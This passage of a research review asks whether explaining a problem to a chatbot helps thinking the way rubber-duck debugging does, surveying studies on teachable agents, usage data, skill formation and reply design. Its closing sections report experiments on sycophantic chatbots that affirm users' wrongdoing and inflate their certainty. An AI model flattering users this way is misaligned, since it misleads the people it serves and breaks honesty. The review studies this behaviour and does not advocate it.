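Roscoe and Chi described this problem in 2007, after reviewing research on students who tutor other students. They distinguished "knowledge-telling", in which tutors recite what they know, from "knowledge-building", in which they rework it. Jin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains*, describe knowledge-telling as passing on information without reflecting on it or reorganising it, and add that learners often do this when nothing prompts them to do more. A programmer who tells a beginner that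 "a `for` loop goes through the list and `range` gives it the positions" is reciting something true that would not expose the missing price. If the beginner asks why there is a "minus one", the programmer has to work out which positions the loop visits, which is where the bug is.

*Natural Language Communication with a Conversational Teachable Agent* (Love, Law and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that rewording is the useful part of explaining. In the study, 46 adults taught two computer pupils about rocks, one by clicking on sentences in an article and the other by typing the information, preferably in their own words. The two methods produced similar gains on a test, although typing was so much slower that people taught only 12 points that way, compared with 19 by clicking. When typing, people whose sentences differed more from the article learned more about the particular rocks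 they had taught (a correlation of 0.35). That may be because rewording helps, or because people who already understand a text find it easier to reword.

It may also matter that people type to a chatbot rather than speak. Hoogerheide, Deijkers and colleagues (2016), in *Gaining from explaining*, found that explaining to imaginary students on video improved learning, but writing to them did not. Writers may feel the presence of an audience less. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Wang's finding that students do better when they feel the audience less, although an intermediate level may work best. Lachner and colleagues also list a 2021 experiment in which students explained a text about immunology aloud, in writing, or in a written chat. None of the three groups learned reliably more than students who tried to recall the text.

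### When the pupil is a language model

Older computer pupils like Betty could handle only the material their designers had prepared. A language model can play a beginner in almost any subject, and several teams have used one this way. These pupils also ask questions, so the experiments measure the combined effect of putting ideas into words, having a listener and getting replies.

Jin and colleagues taught music theory to 28 Chinese university students and then gave them an hour to analyse a movement of a Mozart piano sonata. Sixteen did this while teaching Chat Melody, a GPT-4 chatbot that played the part of a pupil, and 12 worked alone with the course materials. Scores on a knowledge test rose from 48.6 to 57.3 among those who taught the chatbot and fell from 51.9 to 50.1 among those who worked alone. Four people had dropped out of the group working alone, which makes the comparison less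 reliable.

The students with a pupil also reported less mental effort, the opposite of what the protégé effect predicts. Chat Melody's questions may explain this. In one, it lists the notes E, G, C and G in the right hand and asks what chord they form. With questions like that, Chat Melody shows the student where to look, as a tutor would, so the gain is weak evidence for a listener effect.

*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten students learned English words and idioms that they had got wrong on a test. They studied some without a model and taught others to a GPT-4o pupil, correcting a sentence that misused the word and then explaining the correction for three minutes. They remembered more of the words they had taught after three days and again after seven, though not immediately afterwards. One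 student scored 60% lower with the pupil and called the sessions stressful. Several noticed that the pupil kept asking the same questions. If they still benefited, the quality of its questions can't have mattered much, which would fit a listener effect, but ten students are too few to establish one.

Chen and colleagues used a programming puzzle, placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. After watching the same videos, 20 students taught ChatGPT to write the program and 21 wrote it themselves. Those who taught ChatGPT did better on a knowledge test (11.9 out of 15 against 10.8). When everyone then wrote out a solution in structured plain language, the students who had taught ChatGPT scored higher for clarity (4.2 out of 5 against 3.3) but not for correctness (3.8 against 3.9). Chen and colleagues think this is because ChatGPT tended to write correct code whatever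 the students told it, which left them few bugs to find. The students who wrote their own programs submitted an average of 2.9 attempts before finishing, compared with 1.95 for those who taught ChatGPT.

A language model playing a beginner tends to slip into sounding like an expert, because it usually knows the subject already. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem novice-to-expert drift and notes that it is worse when designers rely on instructions without changing what the model knows. A teacher who notices the drift has little reason to explain carefully.

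*Learning by Teaching* (Yang, Pujara and Li, 2025) uses invented problems that no model could have seen. In one, the letters A and B stand for the digits 0 and 1, and a number is positive in capitals and negative in lower case, so baba is the negative of BABA. The student has to write instructions clear enough for the model to solve the problem repeatedly. Students at Queens College in New York who did these exercises performed significantly better than students in earlier years. But classes differ from year to year for many reasons, and the students could also see whether the model had succeeded, feedback a silent listener would not have given.

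People write more when they teach a model than when it teaches them. Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, had 36 computer science students teach one topic to a GPT-4o pupil and then learn another from a GPT-4o tutor. The typical student wrote 565 words to the pupil and 284 to the tutor, and the messages to the pupil were nearly three times as long. Quiz scores showed no difference in learning, but the quiz was so easy that the median score was 10 out of 10 after both teaching and tutoring.

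The students also showed less intellectual humility when they were teaching than when they were being taught. Arun and colleagues used a model to identify messages that showed humility, such as by admitting a gap in understanding or being open to correction. On average, 24% of a student's messages to the tutor did so, compared with 10% of their messages to the pupil. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is more acceptable in a learner than in a teacher. This is a reason to be careful about playing the expert when trying to find a mistake in one's own reasoning.

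### Shaping the story for the listener

People adjust which facts they include and how they describe them to suit a listener, and they may later remember the version they told as the truth. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect, after an experiment by Higgins and Rholes (1978).

Higgins and Rholes had students read a description of a man whose behaviour could be seen kindly or unkindly. Someone who rarely changes his mind, for example, can be called persistent or stubborn. The students then described him in writing to a reader they believed either liked or disliked him, and they slanted their descriptions to match. When they were later asked to recall the original text, their memories leaned the same way as their descriptions, and so did their opinions of the man. Students who learned the reader's attitude but never wrote a description did not show this effect, so writing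 the slanted description seems to have changed what the others believed.

The effect also depends on who the listener is. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) had German students write for a German or a Turkish reader. The students slanted their messages for both, but their memories shifted only when the reader was German. The researchers argue that people adopt the slanted version when they trust the audience enough to feel that they have reached a shared view.

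A rubber duck has no opinion, so people can't adjust their account to suit it. Chatbot users don't know the chatbot's opinion at the start of a conversation, but they may expect sympathy, and they can start to guess its opinion from the first reply. Suppose someone writes that their brother "ignored" a message when they know only that he didn't answer it. If the rest of the conversation builds on that word, they may later remember that he ignored them.

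## What users do: explaining the problem, asking for the answer, and in which order

The second premise of the rubber duck argument is that people who talk to a model put their problem into words. Whether this is true depends on what they type and how much they have worked out beforehand.

### Two messages about the same loop

The programmer whose loop misses the last price could paste the code and write "fix this". That message leaves out what the program is for, what the programmer has tried and what they believe about the code. A colleague would have to ask, but a current model would probably guess from the name `prices` that the loop should cover all of them, delete the "minus one" and return working code.

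Or the programmer could write, "This should add up five prices and print 28. It prints 18, so it's 10 short. I've checked that the list is complete. I subtracted one from the length so that the loop would end at position 4." Comparing the expected total with the actual one gives a difference of 10, which is also the last price in the list, and the programmer may notice this before sending the message. If they don't, they or the model can still check the claim about the loop in the last sentence.

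Only a message that explains the problem can produce an articulation effect, but the model may return the same corrected line to a message that just asks for a fix. Someone who wants working code therefore has little reason to write the longer explanation. Some messages do both, such as "Fix this, I think it stops one short because of the `range`", which makes it hard to count how often people explain.

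### What the usage figures count

The largest published counts come from the companies that run the chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported on 1.5 million conversations, which software sorted so that researchers did not have to read them. The software classified 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to become better informed or make better decisions. Doing means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, and expressing covers everything else.

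People ask ChatGPT for finished work more often in their jobs than outside them. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises the 2025 study, puts doing at 56% of work messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category. These figures probably understate doing, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and accounts managed by organisations.

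Anthropic (2026) divides conversations differently, into "augmentation", in which the model collaborates with the user and complements their abilities, and "automation", in which the user hands the task over. According to the trade publication PPC Land, augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, compared with 52% the previous November. But when businesses connected their own software to Claude, Anthropic classed 77% of the use as automation in September 2025. Often no person is typing in such cases, so no one is explaining a problem.

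A third way to classify conversations is by what they produce. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common products of a conversation with Claude were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The share for explanations was 25% in personal conversations and 9% in work conversations, where documents and reports were the most common product at 20%.

All three schemes sort messages or conversations by what the user wants or gets, or by how the work is shared. None of them records whether the user explained anything. "What does `range(4)` do?" counts as asking, though it contains no reasoning, and a request to rewrite the loop counts as doing even if the user writes two paragraphs of careful explanation first. Claude wrote the explanations in Anthropic's 17%. Klint's long messages about socks might count as expressing, since Klint barely reads the replies,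 but OpenAI also puts play in that category.

A few of Anthropic's other measurements are slightly more relevant to whether users explain their problems. Its software estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply, and the replies averaged about one year higher. The gap was widest when users described something for Claude to build, such as an image (2.6 years) or a game (1.9). Anthropic suggests that the gap is partly stylistic, because prompts are "often terse and informal". A terse prompt has little room for an explanation, although a short, plain sentence can still contain the crucial reason.

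The same report compares how people get a blog post written. In chat or Cowork, another Anthropic product, the typical conversation that produced one took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, where the model carries out longer tasks by itself, the typical session contained one human prompt. Thirteen rounds give a person more chances to say what they think, but every round after the first could also be a brief editing request such as "shorter" or "less formal".

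*How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that users also rate advice-seeking conversations more highly than requests to complete a task. In it, Aaron Chatterji, one of the study's authors, compares using ChatGPT to turning to "a friend, coworker or mentor". People can ask a mentor for advice without having thought about the problem first, so the comparison doesn't establish whether ChatGPT users think before they ask. The usage figures do show that a large share of conversations are not requests for finished work, and in those it would be natural for users to explain their problem.

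### Programmers learning a new library

To find out whether the way people use a model matters, researchers have to see what people type and then test them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did both in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

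Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which appeared in a panel beside the code and could write the full solution on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts, could read Trio code and could find errors in it.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. If the assistant had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be luck, although four people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

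The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned to debug by resolving these errors unaided. Some of those with the assistant said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

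Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. They described six styles, which covered 24 of the 26 people:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
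| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers who had no assistant. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%, so nearly all of the overall loss came from that half.

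The people in the first three rows mostly asked for explanations rather than giving them, so those rows are not evidence for rubber ducking. Across the whole group, participants asked the assistant to explain something in 79 queries (one person wanted to know whether Trio's sleep function accepts fractions of a second), to write code in 51 and to help with errors in 9. They also had little reason to explain their problem, because the assistant could already see their code and the instructions, they had been told to finish as fast as they could, and they received the same fee whatever they learned.

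Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total composing their queries, and up to six on a single one. In the recordings, they reread the instructions and rewrote their questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this time may have helped them understand the task, which would be an articulation effect before the assistant replied. They didn't test the idea, and activity alone seems to have helped little. The people who kept asking the assistant to find or check errors sent between 5 and 15 queries each, took the longest and scored the lowest on the quiz. People who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

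### Style is a choice

The assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose whether to ask it about concepts or for the whole solution, so the table may not be a reliable guide to using a chatbot well. Someone who already half understood this kind of programming could ask a question or two, write the code alone and do well on the quiz, and might have done just as well after letting the assistant write everything. Someone who was lost might keep pasting in errors, and their confusion would then explain both how they used the assistant and how they scored. The groups are also so small that one unusual person could change the order of the rows. Anthropic says this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link.

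The link between AI use and skill growth can depend on who the users are. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025 for signs of AI in how they practised. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests, one for university students and one for secondary schools. Among newer users who reached the university contest, a larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with better performance where AI was unavailable. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests filters out people who let AI replace their practice and keeps those who use it to practise better.

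Other experiments share a weakness with Shen and Tamkin's, in that they randomise access to AI but only observe how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) groups these studies together. One of them, by Contractor and Reyes (2026), followed 211 people and found the opposite overall effect, with access to an assistant raising later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The contrast between styles of use was similar, though. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In a further set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later unassisted work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

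Because the contrast appears in studies that disagree about the overall effect, it is unlikely to be a fluke of Shen and Tamkin's tiny groups. But self-selection could produce it in every study, since curious and capable people can choose to ask for explanations. Researchers could settle the matter by assigning the style at random, for instance by requiring a randomly chosen half of the users to write out their own reasoning before each request.

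### Randomising the order

Researchers can control when people use a chatbot more easily than how they use it, because they can switch the chatbot on and off. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) did this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* with 393 people, who each played a city council member. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and released the company from future liability. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay justifying their decision.

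Participants worked from seven documents that conflicted and varied in reliability. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet, and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Some participants had 30 minutes and others had 10, which had felt rushed in pilot studies. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to have access to a GPT-4o chatbot, loaded with all seven documents, in the first third of their time (early), throughout, in the last third (late), or never.

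An essay earned a point for each valid argument from the documents, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repetition. Zhi and colleagues used a language model to mark the essays and checked its marks against a human marker's for 100 participants. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory, earning up to one point per document.

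| | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes, those with the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays. They scored reliably higher than the late group, who got access with just over three minutes left. In the late group, 38% said they used the chatbot little or not at all. The early group scored about one point higher than people with no access, a difference that could be due to chance.

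With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who had begun alone wrote better essays. No two of the four groups differed reliably in essay score, so the harm from early access is a trend rather than an established fact. The experiment does establish that timing had a different effect on people with 10 minutes than on people with 30. Chance would produce a contrast that strong less than one time in a thousand. People with 30 minutes outscored people with 10 by 3.9 points in the late group, 3.0 in the group that never had the chatbot, 1.2 in the group that had it throughout, and 0.7 in the early group.

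The evidence of harm is firmer for memory. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled one document fewer than those who never had it, a statistically reliable difference. The early group fell between them, a result of borderline statistical significance. People who had the chatbot throughout also judged which documents to trust less accurately, with 34% correct against 44% for those without it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

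The early-access and late-access groups both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, so if the difference in their essays is real, it must come from the order. The group with access throughout could also have worked alone for 20 minutes before using the chatbot, but its average score was a point lower than the late-access group's, so people seem not to wait when they can use the chatbot from the start.

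### What working alone first might protect

Most people who started with the chatbot didn't have it write their essay, and copying was rare. When they had 30 minutes, they most often said they had used it to check facts, clarify points they were unsure about, or summarise documents. People with access throughout opened fewer documents while writing than people without the chatbot (an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6). They also saw more valid arguments in the chatbot's replies (6.7 on average) than they included in their essays (4.4).

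Zhi and colleagues counted how many of each person's arguments had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who began alone produced about two more such arguments when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. The increase was 0.28 for people with early access and 0.07 for those with access throughout. The researchers suspect that the first replies anchored people, who then used the remaining time to develop what they had already seen instead of looking for more.

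In two earlier experiments that Zhi and colleagues cite, people also did better when they started work before using a language model. Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave students explanations written by a model while they practised mathematics. The explanations helped most on a later test when students had attempted the problems first. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that writers' ideas were less original when they used a model throughout a creative task than when they used it only in the second half.

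The three experiments measured different things, and working alone first may have helped in a different way in each. A student who has tried a problem knows which step failed and can look for that step in the explanation. A writer who starts alone has some ideas that the model's suggestions didn't influence. The people deciding about the water had read the documents themselves, so they had more to compare with the chatbot's replies. Only the 10-minute half of Zhi's experiment was rushed, and there the advantage of waiting disappeared.

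Getting the chatbot late also helped people consider both sides. People tend to collect arguments for the side they have chosen, and among those given 30 minutes, the people who never had the chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays. Their arguments on one side outnumbered those on the other by an average of 4.4, compared with 3.4 in the late group, which made about the same number of arguments in total. Eight of the 48 people in the late group had argued only against the offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

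One participant in the late group read the documents, reached a decision, wrote the essay, and only then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept or reject the offer. Anyone classifying that message without seeing the essay would think it came from someone who had done no thinking. So people may put more of their reasoning into words than their prompts suggest, if they do it in a notebook or a draft before they open the chatbot. But the experiment required everyone to write an essay, so it can't show how many people do this when they don't have to.

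Some teachers have students work on a problem before consulting AI. Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, describe two engineering courses with 140 students. Groups first came up with questions about the ethics of the internet and worked through them together, then asked AI for other perspectives and criticism of their analysis. The students thought the timing affected what they learned. These opinions come from surveys without a control group, so they show that the routine is feasible but not whether it works. Qadir and Khan also suggest that turning to AI at the first difficulty, as students commonly do, may be the least effective timing.

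Anyone who explains a problem fully in their first message to a chatbot works alone until they send it. That might be enough time for the programmer with the loop, who has only one line to explain and can spot the error from the missing 10, but the people with seven documents and 10 minutes needed more help. They did worst when they had to work without the chatbot for the first two thirds of that time.

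## How the model replies: questions, answers and agreement

A model might reply to the programmer's explanation of the loop with a question, a corrected line, or praise for the whole message, including the false claim that the loop ends at position 4. The third premise of the rubber duck argument, that replies don't undo the gain from explaining, could hold for some of these replies but not others.

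### A diary and three chatbots

In *Thinking Assistants* (2023, revised 2024), Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni asked 80 adults to think for at least five minutes about whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more over the next five years. A quarter of the participants wrote their thoughts in an empty text box, which the researchers called a diary, and got no reply. The rest each talked to one of three chatbots.

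One chatbot only asked questions. Each of its messages was a short reaction, such as "I see", and an open question, such as which values were most important in the person's life. Another only gave advice. When a participant asked how to decide, it sent a long numbered list of strategies. The third gave two or three sentences of guidance and then asked a question, such as "What aspects of your life are non-negotiable for you?"

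Two raters counted the reasons and decision strategies that each person discussed. They weren't told which group a text came from, although a diary is easy to tell from a chat. The average was 2.7 per person. Among the 78 people whose data the researchers kept, those with the combined chatbot discussed reliably more than each of the other three groups. The overall test gave F(3,72) = 13.25, where F compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. If the kind of reply made no difference, F would be close to 1, and a value this high would occur less than one time in a thousand.

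Neither the chatbot that only asked questions nor the one that only gave advice did reliably better than writing in a diary without replies. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

Participants also rated how deeply they had thought and whether the task had given them new insights. These ratings did not differ between the groups. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge their own thinking poorly, and cite earlier research in which self-assessments correlated only weakly (0.29) with outside standards. But the participants may have been right, and the raters may have measured something other than better thinking.

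The sessions differed in length, which is a problem for the count. People with a diary could stop after five minutes and 30 words, while people with a chatbot had to exchange at least ten messages. People are likely to mention more reasons in a longer session. That would favour all three chatbots over the diary, which makes the diary's performance more impressive, but it can't explain why the combined chatbot beat the other two.

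A more serious problem is that the combined chatbot had extra information. Park and colleagues gave it notes from professional consultants on balancing work and family, which suggested setting aside time for family, not bringing work home, and using calendars and to-do lists. The raters counted strategies that people "discussed in the conversation". If the chatbot suggested leaving work at the office and the participant replied that they would stop checking email in the evening, the raters might have credited the participant with the chatbot's idea. The raters were told to ignore repetition and paraphrase, but these instructions seem intended to stop them from counting one strategy twice.

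A follow-up makes this explanation more plausible. Twelve new raters read conversations with the asking chatbot and the combined chatbot. They thought the combined chatbot's questions showed more interest in the person's answers, but saw no difference in the effort people put into those answers. If people tried equally hard and still voiced more reasons, some of them may have come from the chatbot. Researchers could check by counting only the reasons that the chatbot had not already mentioned, as Zhi and colleagues did with arguments about the polluted water.

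Park and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a well-informed chatbot can bring more reasons into a conversation, but weak evidence that it makes people reason better. Eight of the 20 people who used the chatbot that gave advice found its messages too long and crowded. People who used the chatbot that asked questions often found them hard to answer, and felt that they "weren't really going anywhere". The researchers had told this chatbot that it was incapable of giving information, which must have made it hard for the chatbot to ask anything useful.

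### Explaining back, counterarguments and hints

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested what people understood after working with a chatbot. The 85 participants, mostly students at European universities, had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

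Each person used one of four randomly assigned chatbots. The ordinary chatbot gave a single, comprehensive answer, as ChatGPT typically does. The explain-back chatbot gave an answer, asked the user to explain it in their own words, and corrected any mistakes. The counterargument chatbot followed its answer with objections and questions about plausible alternatives. The hint chatbot guided users one step at a time and showed the full solution only if they pressed a button.

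The table compares the groups. Where it gives a difference, the figure is the group's advantage over the ordinary chatbot in standard deviations.

| Chatbot | Own rating on the concept, out of 5 | Grade on the concept | Grade on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 1.90 out of 3 | 1.40 out of 4 |
| Explain-back | 4.32 | 2.36 out of 3 (+0.74) | +0.70 |
| Counterargument | Above 4.32 | +0.32 | +0.74 |
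| Hint | Above 4.32 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

All six differences favour the redesigned chatbots, but only the hint chatbot's advantage on the puzzle is reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. This is also the least surprising result, because a person who receives a hint still has to take the next step, rather than reading a complete solution they may not follow.

The self-ratings fit what Rozenblit and Keil found when they asked people to explain how zippers work. On the concept task, people who used the ordinary chatbot placed themselves 91% of the way up the rating scale and earned 63% of the available marks. The explain-back group placed themselves 83% of the way up and earned 79%. The 28-point gap in the ordinary chatbot group is only a rough measure of overconfidence, because people who rate themselves a 4 aren't predicting a particular grade. But the people who had to explain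 the concept felt a little less sure of it and seem to have understood it somewhat better.

The group with the ordinary chatbot had an AI that answered everything they asked, so it is misleading for Eleftheriou and colleagues to describe this group, at one point, as showing how hard it is to learn "without AI support". Nobody in the experiment worked alone or explained anything to a rubber duck. The results suggest that some replies are better than others, but can't show whether an ordinary answer is worse than no reply, or whether even a good hint is better than thinking in silence.

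The three redesigned chatbots also usually kept their replies to a paragraph or two and had buttons for summaries and quizzes, which the ordinary one lacked. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the explain-back group finished the concept task faster than the ordinary group, but the signs of the figures in their results suggest that it was slower. If so, some of its advantage could come from spending longer on the concept.

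Whatever the size of the benefit, the explain-back chatbot shows that a reply can help by getting the user to explain. One participant remarked, "So if I have to explain it, I first must understand." A programmer who types "fix this" skips the explanation, but a reply that prompts them for one gives them another chance to provide it.

People may not explain their thinking or answer questions when a chatbot invites them to. Participants using the explain-back chatbot gave only about one explanation per task, and some didn't realise that its request to explain was addressed to them. The counterargument chatbot presented about 2.5 quizzes per task, of which people answered 0.8. People with the hint chatbot hardly ever pressed the buttons for hints or solutions, though they sent it more messages than people sent the ordinary chatbot.

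### What makes a question useful

An earlier experiment changed the form of the reply but kept its information much the same. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some saw an AI system's explanation of its verdict, and others saw the relevant information turned into a question. People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

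Suppose someone claims that crime rose after a new mayor took office, so the mayor must have caused it. The model's reply could be an explanation that one event can follow another without being caused by it. It could instead be a question, such as "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that the mayor caused it?" The question directs attention to the weak step but leaves the person to judge it.

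A question helps only if it points to the right step. Danry and colleagues used a system that was always correct, so its questions always did. If the error is elsewhere and a model asks the programmer whether any prices are missing from the list, the question could mislead them as much as a false statement would. A good question contains much of the answer, which may be why the uninformed questions in Park's experiment had so little effect. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite a study of school chatbots by Blasco and Charisi (2024) as evidence that questions alone can make students more engaged without teaching them more.

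A statement isn't necessarily worse than a question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. For the programmer, a one-sided explanation would be that `range(len(prices))` visits every price. A contrastive one would add, "You may expect `range(4)` to include 4, but it stops at 3." This addresses the belief that caused the bug, and will be useful the next time the programmer writes a loop.

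Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends showing questions beside a model's output and cites Danry's experiment in support. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### Prompts that force people to stop

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that people must complete before they can accept a model's work. The 214 participants each reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, all written by GPT-4o. One plan was for an analysis of customer reviews of a productivity app. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans and carried it over into the draft.

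Before giving feedback, one group of participants had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button marked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But neither group differed reliably from the people who only clicked the button, so the assumptions prompt may seem effective mainly because the what-if question did badly.

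A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt, although the unadjusted figures had put that prompt first. It also reversed the order of the other groups and found drafts with planted errors easier to judge than sound ones, although people had done worse on them. The simplest explanation for these reversals is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the adjusted result favours the assumptions prompt by a wide margin. It would be unwise to rely on the adjusted result in either direction until someone checks this.

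Participants found the what-if question more helpful, though it was associated with the worst performance. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research by Buçinca and others, in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

### A listener that agrees

A chatbot might also praise the programmer's faulty explanation, which a rubber duck can't do. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes it partly to training on human feedback, in which people's ratings shape how the model responds. The paper suggests asking a chatbot, "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" and then asking again with "shorter" instead of "longer". The chatbot is likely to say yes both times.

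A model can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of someone who writes, "I think I did something wrong". If the model replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with them but tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, because the model affirms the person and their actions instead of a claim.

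A calm reply can be just as uncritical as an enthusiastic one, so tone is not a dependable sign of uncritical agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic, the two groups of chatbots differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement but only 0.46 in excitement.

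To measure how common social sycophancy is, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but eleven leading models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One writer had left rubbish in a park that had no bins, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The version of the study published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

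The 2025 version describes two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models for some participants and not sycophantic for the others.

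People who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to include that person's perspective. Someone who has described only their own side of a quarrel probably needs that perspective most, and can't get it from a silent rubber duck.

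However, both groups received replies. In the imagined conflicts, one reply supported the writer and the other took the side of the forum's readers, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure. In the real conflicts, sycophancy left people more convinced, but no readers had voted on who was at fault, so the experiment can't show how many of those people were wrong.

### Certainty about politics

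*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, some with one told to question them, and some with one that had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs instead of gun control. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation.

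Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and talking to a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. After talking to the sycophantic chatbots, people were also more inclined to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Yet they saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

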